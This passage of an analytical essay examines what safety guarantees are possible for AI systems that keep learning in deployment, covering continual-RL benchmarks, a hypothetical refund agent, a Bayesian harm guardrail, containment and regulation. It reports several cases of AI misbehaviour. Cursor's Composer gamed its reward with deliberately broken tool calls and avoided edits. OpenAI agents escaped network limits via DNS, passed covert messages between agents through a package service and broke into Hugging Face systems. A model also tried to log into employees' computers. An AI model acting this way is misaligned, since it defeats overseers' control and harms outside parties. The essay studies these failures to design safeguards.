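These figures are weak evidence about recovery from a single change. The traffic changed with probability one half at every step, so each window of 1,000 steps contained about 500 changes. Without the safety system, the violation rate was also almost the same 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a change, at 7.0%. The system reduced violations in constantly changing traffic, but the paper doesn't report how much this lowered task performance. Its theory consists of proof sketches. One shows that the risk rises at most in proportion to the size of the shift, if the environment's behaviour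 has a known sensitivity to context.

### Remembering how to be safe

Adapting to new conditions can erase what an agent learned about old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured how eight algorithms handle this problem when they also have to stay safe. In one benchmark, a simulated two-legged runner had to move as fast as possible without exceeding 3.2 metres per second. The runner lost a leg or got one back every million steps.

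The team used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, as the baseline. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a common remedy for forgetting, penalises changes to the network weights that mattered most in earlier tasks. The team's own Safe EWC also subtracts five times the cost from the reward as a safety penalty. CPO and CPPO-PID are safety methods with no special protection against forgetting. The table gives averages over five seeds. Forgetting is the drop in reward when a task returns, as a share of the range of rewards.

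| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Total safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 |

Coursey and colleagues conclude that staying safe conflicts with remembering earlier tasks. CPO's results fit this conclusion, but CPPO-PID was nearly as safe and forgot no more than PPO. In a similar benchmark with a four-legged robot, a safety method forgot the least of all the algorithms tested. However, most of those algorithms were still improving when the tasks returned, which kept forgetting low.

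The results for a robot arm show a clearer conflict between safety and finishing the task. The arm had to close a tap, push a button and shut a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. CPO succeeded in 85% of attempts, with a safety cost of about 69,000. Safe EWC reduced the cost to about 25,000 but succeeded in 14% of attempts. CPPO-PID had the lowest cost, about 18,000, but succeeded in 1%.

When the task changed from the tap to the button, CPO's safety cost jumped, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. It jumped again when the button task returned later. Safe EWC's safety cost did not jump, but this may be partly because its arm rarely completed the task and so came near the mug less often.

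The team also tried adding the safety penalty to the training loss instead of the reward. The results matched, to every reported digit, those of EWC without a safety penalty. The paper suggests that the penalty was too weak, but identical results suggest that it had no effect at all. One possible reason is that a recorded cost is a fixed number during the update, so adding it to the loss doesn't change the direction in which the network learns.

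The study contains no safety theorem, and its constraints limit average cost, so an agent can satisfy them despite a burst of violations just after a change. The algorithms were also given the time at which each task began. Without that information, an agent would keep using its old policy until it detected the change.

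## What can be promised for AI systems that learn in deployment

Most of the experiments so far involved robots and vehicles, many of them simulated. Language models now learn in deployment too. The software company Cursor retrains Composer, the model in its coding assistant, on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text a language model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the current version. It converts the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and tests the new version. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases it.

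Cursor trains its coding agent on live use because a simulator can imitate a programmer's computer much better than it can imitate the programmer. In a comparison with live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These figures measure usefulness but not harm, such as a deleted file or a new security hole. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar loop for code completion, in which the reward depends on whether the user accepts a suggestion within ten seconds. A suggestion with a hidden security flaw therefore earns the full reward if the user accepts it in that time.

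### What has gone wrong so far

Cursor's Composer model twice learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor's team at first discarded any example in which the model sent an invalid command to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to send broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never earned a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since code it hadn't written couldn't lower its score. The team noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

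Jackson and colleagues argue that live use makes such tricks easier to catch, because users complain, whereas a simulator records a higher score. This is true of faults that users notice, but complaints give less protection against harm that appears months later or affects someone other than the user.

Exploration can also affect outsiders while a model is still in training. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent training on an information-search task exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took another 2.5 hours to stop the job. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable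 models until 1 October.

An agent that saves notes and reads them in later tasks can change its behaviour without retraining. Developers may not know that the notes exist. During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's models wrote files to an internal service for software packages and used them to share messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

### Five premises for a refund agent

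Of the earlier guarantees, Conformal Policy Control best suits a language model because it needs no kernel, norm bound or slope limit. It limits how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. A hypothetical online shop has an agent that handles 10,000 refund requests a week and gets new weights every weekend, trained on that week's conversations. In this example, a violation is a refund that the shop's rules forbid or a refusal of one that they allow.

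**A fallback of known risk.** The natural fallback is last week's version, but the shop knows that version's risk only if someone has checked its decisions. If staff review 1,000 random decisions and find ten wrong, they can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar requests is below about 1.7%. A script that refunds only parcels the courier has marked as lost would be easier to analyse but a poor starting point for learning, because Conformal Policy Control never permits an action that the safe policy has zero probability of taking.

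**A guarantee needs a harm signal that is observed and correct.** Customers who receive money they weren't owed seldom complain, so complaints miss many errors. Worse, the agent can learn which failures go unrecorded, as Composer's broken commands show. Suppose 1,000 of the shop's weekly requests are hard, with an error rate of 10%, and the other 9,000 are easy, with an error rate of 1%. The overall rate is 1.9%. If the shop discards conversations that end without a decision, the agent may learn to stall on the hard requests. The recorded rate then falls to 1%, while 1,000 customers get no answer. Reweighting the old records can't correct this, because it estimates only the recorded harm.

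Developers can test a monitor on known failures. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model had tried without a good reason to log in to other employees' computers. Such a replay is useful evidence about the kinds of failure that someone had already noticed, but developers can't use it to estimate how many others there are.

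**Bounded losses.** The calibration formula requires a maximum possible loss and counts the next action as if it caused that loss. With 1,000 equally weighted records and a maximum refund of €200, this adds about €0.20 per request to the estimated loss, or about €20 if the maximum is €20,000. The shop can enforce a maximum refund by setting the limit in payment software that the agent can't change, but it can't limit every harm this way. If the agent gives a customer's address to someone who is stalking her, the harm is irreversible, and any figure the shop chose as the maximum would be arbitrary.

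Prinster and colleagues state in a footnote that their reasoning about old and new data assumes a stationary environment. A shop's customers are unlikely to satisfy this assumption. Suppose 1% of requests are fraudulent, and the agent wrongly decides half of these and 1% of the honest ones. Its overall error rate is about 1.5%. If fraudsters share a phrase that works and their requests rise to 10% of the total, the error rate rises to 5.9% even though the agent hasn't changed. This is a feedback shift, because the agent's own policy attracted the extra requests, but the usual correction for the agent's choice of actions doesn't cover a change in who writes to it.

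**Computable policy likelihoods.** A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, so a developer with full access can multiply these to get the probability of a whole reply. Small differences between model versions also multiply. If the new version makes every token of a 200-token reply 2% more likely, the whole reply becomes about 52 times as likely (1.02²⁰⁰). A few old records can then dominate the risk estimate.

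The shop could compare the final decisions alone, but it could only estimate the probability of a refund by sampling, because that probability is a sum over every conversation that leads to one. If the agent keeps notes, the shop must also store the notes that the old version had at the time, because that version's probabilities depended on them. A shop that rents its model from another company may not have access to the probabilities.

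### A promise for one week

The shop can avoid the likelihoods by testing each new version directly. Suppose it freezes the version for a week, and staff check each of the first 2,000 decisions before it takes effect. They reverse 20. With 95% confidence, the error rate on such requests is at most about 1.5%, and the agent handles the remaining 8,000 requests alone. The shop could then defend this promise:

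*This week, on requests like those we checked, this version's rate of wrong refund decisions, as our staff judge them, is at most 1.5%, with 95% confidence. No refund will exceed €200.*

At a rate of 1.5%, the agent would make about 120 wrong decisions in the 8,000 unsupervised requests and could wrongly pay out up to €24,000. The promise gives no assurance to an individual customer. For instance, all 120 errors could fall on customers who write poor English. The promise also doesn't cover insults, leaked addresses or anything else the staff didn't check for.

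The confidence covers only one week. To make the same promise for a whole year, the shop can divide the 5% among the 52 weeks. With 20 errors in 2,000, this raises the bound only from about 1.5% to 1.9%. But stricter statistics can't ensure that the mix of requests stays the same. If the shop runs its checks on Monday and fraudsters arrive on Thursday, the 1.5% bound no longer applies.

A limit on consequences still works when the statistical premises fail, but it has to be low enough to prevent large losses. On its own, the cap of €200 per refund would permit a loss of €1.6 million over the 8,000 requests. The payment software could also require a person to approve refunds beyond a weekly total of, say, €50,000. This second limit would hold whatever the fraudsters did, though honest customers may have to wait for their refunds in a busy week.

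### A bound for each action

A rate over many requests is little help when one action could be disastrous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes bounding the probability of harm from each action just before the agent takes it, and blocking the action if the bound exceeds a threshold C.

The system keeps a list of theories. Each theory is a complete probabilistic account of how the observations arise, and gives a probability of harm for any action. A theory's initial weight is its prior probability. After each observation, the system multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A theory's new weight is its posterior probability.

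Averaging the theories' harm predictions could let a confident majority drown out the one theory that is right. The guardrail therefore uses the highest harm probability given by any theory that is still plausible. To decide which theories are plausible, it ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let p be the prior probability of the true theory. The theorem states that if α < δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

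P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ max over kept theories i of P(harm | action, theory i)

for every action at every step, however long the agent runs.

The proof uses the same gambling argument as the error bars of Baumann and colleagues. Here the gambler's wealth is one divided by the true theory's posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ, this wealth never reaches 1/δ times its starting value, so the true theory's posterior stays above δp. Since δp is higher than α, the true theory stays on the list, and the highest harm probability on the list is at least as high as the true one.

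This guarantee is frequentist, even though it uses a prior. It doesn't need independent data, so the agent may learn from the results of its own choices. The agent also doesn't have to try harmful actions for the bound to hold.

### What the bound costs

Suppose the true theory has a prior probability of one in a million and δ is 0.01. Then α must be below one in a hundred million, and any theory with a posterior above one in a hundred million can block an action.

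If refunds of some type are harmless but a false theory gives each one a 10% chance of harm, every harmless refund multiplies that theory's weight, relative to the true theory's, by 0.9. If the two theories started with equal weights and the true one now has nearly all the weight, it takes 175 harmless refunds to remove the false one from the list. With C below 10%, the guardrail blocks the agent from making these refunds, so staff have to supply the evidence. No amount of data from December would count against a theory that refunds become harmful on 1 January.

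One in a million is also a high prior probability for a theory. A common kind of prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. Under such a prior, a theory must be about 20 bits or shorter to get one in a million, and a theory of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of plain text, gets about 10⁻³⁰¹.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a small game. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps. The rewards depended on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, with all 1,024 possible strings equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeded a certain level, an explosion ended the episode, which put earning reward in conflict with safety. For δ = 0.01, the theorem requires an α below about 0.00001.

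Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α close to zero rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Values in between gave results similar to a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions. At high values of α, the bound was still above the true harm probability much of the time, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, it was usually too low.

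The threshold C also limits only the risk of a single action. To limit the risk to 1% over an episode of 25 actions, a designer would have to set C at about 0.0004.

### Objections and replies

The bound doesn't apply if the true theory isn't among those considered, which is the problem of misspecification again. Bengio and colleagues reply that for independent data the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory can be closest overall and still wrong about rare harm. A theory that predicts ordinary requests almost perfectly but misses a once-a-year fraud may end up with more posterior probability than one that predicts the fraud but is slightly worse at everything else. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using theories that explain only part of the world, like the cautious stories people tell themselves about what might go wrong, but they leave the bound for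 such theories as an open problem.

A critic could also say that users will simply switch off a guardrail this cautious. As a remedy, the paper suggests a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, which would supply the 175 refunds. Raising α would make the agent more useful immediately, but the theorem no longer applies if α is above δp.

Nobody can compute exact posteriors over a rich set of theories, so Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate them. If the estimate for a dangerous theory is slightly too low, that theory can drop off the list. An agent in training may also learn to find actions whose risk the estimator understates, as Composer found failures that were not penalized. The paper mentions this danger but offers no correction for it.

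The harm signal can contain errors. Suppose one theory is that a variable records actual harm, and another is that it records whatever the logging system reports as harm. Both make the same predictions while the log is accurate, so data can't separate them. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay on the list until the log first fails. If tampering with the log is harmful under the true theory, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt to tamper. After a failure, the second theory fits the data better, and this protection weakens.

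### Safety cases and training offline

Developers of the most capable models rely on a different kind of argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. A theorem could supply one step of such a case. The rest would have to show that the theorem's premises are true, as the shop would have to show that its requests are stable.

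OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes different safeguards for research, internal use and public release. As 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI holds that alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) can't yet prevent harm on its own during research. It therefore relies on containment by restricting what each model can reach, running the work in virtual machines, and cutting the whole cluster off from the internet. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported the internet cutoff in October, after a series of incidents. A central system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

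Containment, like the shop's refund cap, limits consequences whatever the model does, but only if the barriers hold. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out through the package service and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually try to break through, which tests the barriers against attacks those models can devise. The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order to stop, and in September most of the delay came while people were investigating, before the job stopped. OpenAI has since made the stop automatic when its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

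Training offline offers no protection with a system such as Composer, because its training data come from its work for real users. Even at OpenAI, a model that moves to internal use gains access to the internet, staff messages and source code. The company then depends more on the model's alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring.

### Risk in words

The AI developer Anthropic states its conclusions about risk mostly in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk that its models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) use terms such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The 2026 report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, which few of the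 theorems do.

Describing risks in words avoids false precision when nobody can justify a number, but verbal estimates are hard to combine. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean a 75% chance of mitigation, while another takes them to mean 5% and 60%. The first reader calculates a risk of 0.25% and the second a risk of 2%, eight times as high, from the same words.

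METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. That reasoning weakens as a model becomes more capable, so it can't support a lasting promise about a system that keeps learning. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. In November, with much more access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but added that those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early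 warning threshold.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders can verify such reports yet, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training has taught the model to pass them, which is the refund shop's problem with its harm signal on a much larger scale.

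### Rules for systems that keep changing

Regulators have mostly dealt with learning systems by asking developers to plan changes in advance. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before sale and another after any substantial modification. Changes that the developer specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial. If a high-risk system continues to learn, its developer must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so a refund agent would usually fall outside it.

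The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI's governance framework, which addresses these rules and a California law, applies to models the company has released and only in some cases to those it uses internally. Much of the exploration during training therefore falls outside the framework.

The US Food and Drug Administration has a more detailed version of the same idea for medical devices. Under its guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and the expected benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

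| Measure | What it limits | Probability stated |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly check of the refund agent | Behaviour, averaged over requests | At most 1.5% wrong, with 95% confidence |
| Caps on refunds | Consequences | None |
| Guardrail of Bengio and colleagues | Behaviour, one action at a time | Harm at most C per action, with confidence 1 − δ |
| Training offline | Consequences | None |
| Alignment training and tests | Behaviour | None |
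| Anthropic's risk report | Nothing directly, since it assesses other measures | Mostly words, such as "low" |
| EU AI Act on continued learning | Behaviour, through planned changes | None |
| FDA change control plan | Behaviour, through planned changes and tests | None required, but the tests can include one |

The FDA's approach comes closest to the shop's weekly promise, because a manufacturer could write a statistical test into its plan and apply it to every update. The amount of checking depends on how often the system changes. To show with 95% confidence that the harm rate is at most 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 checked cases with no failures. A team of reviewers could do that for a weekly update in a few days. A developer that released a new version every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, would need about 100,000 checked cases a week.
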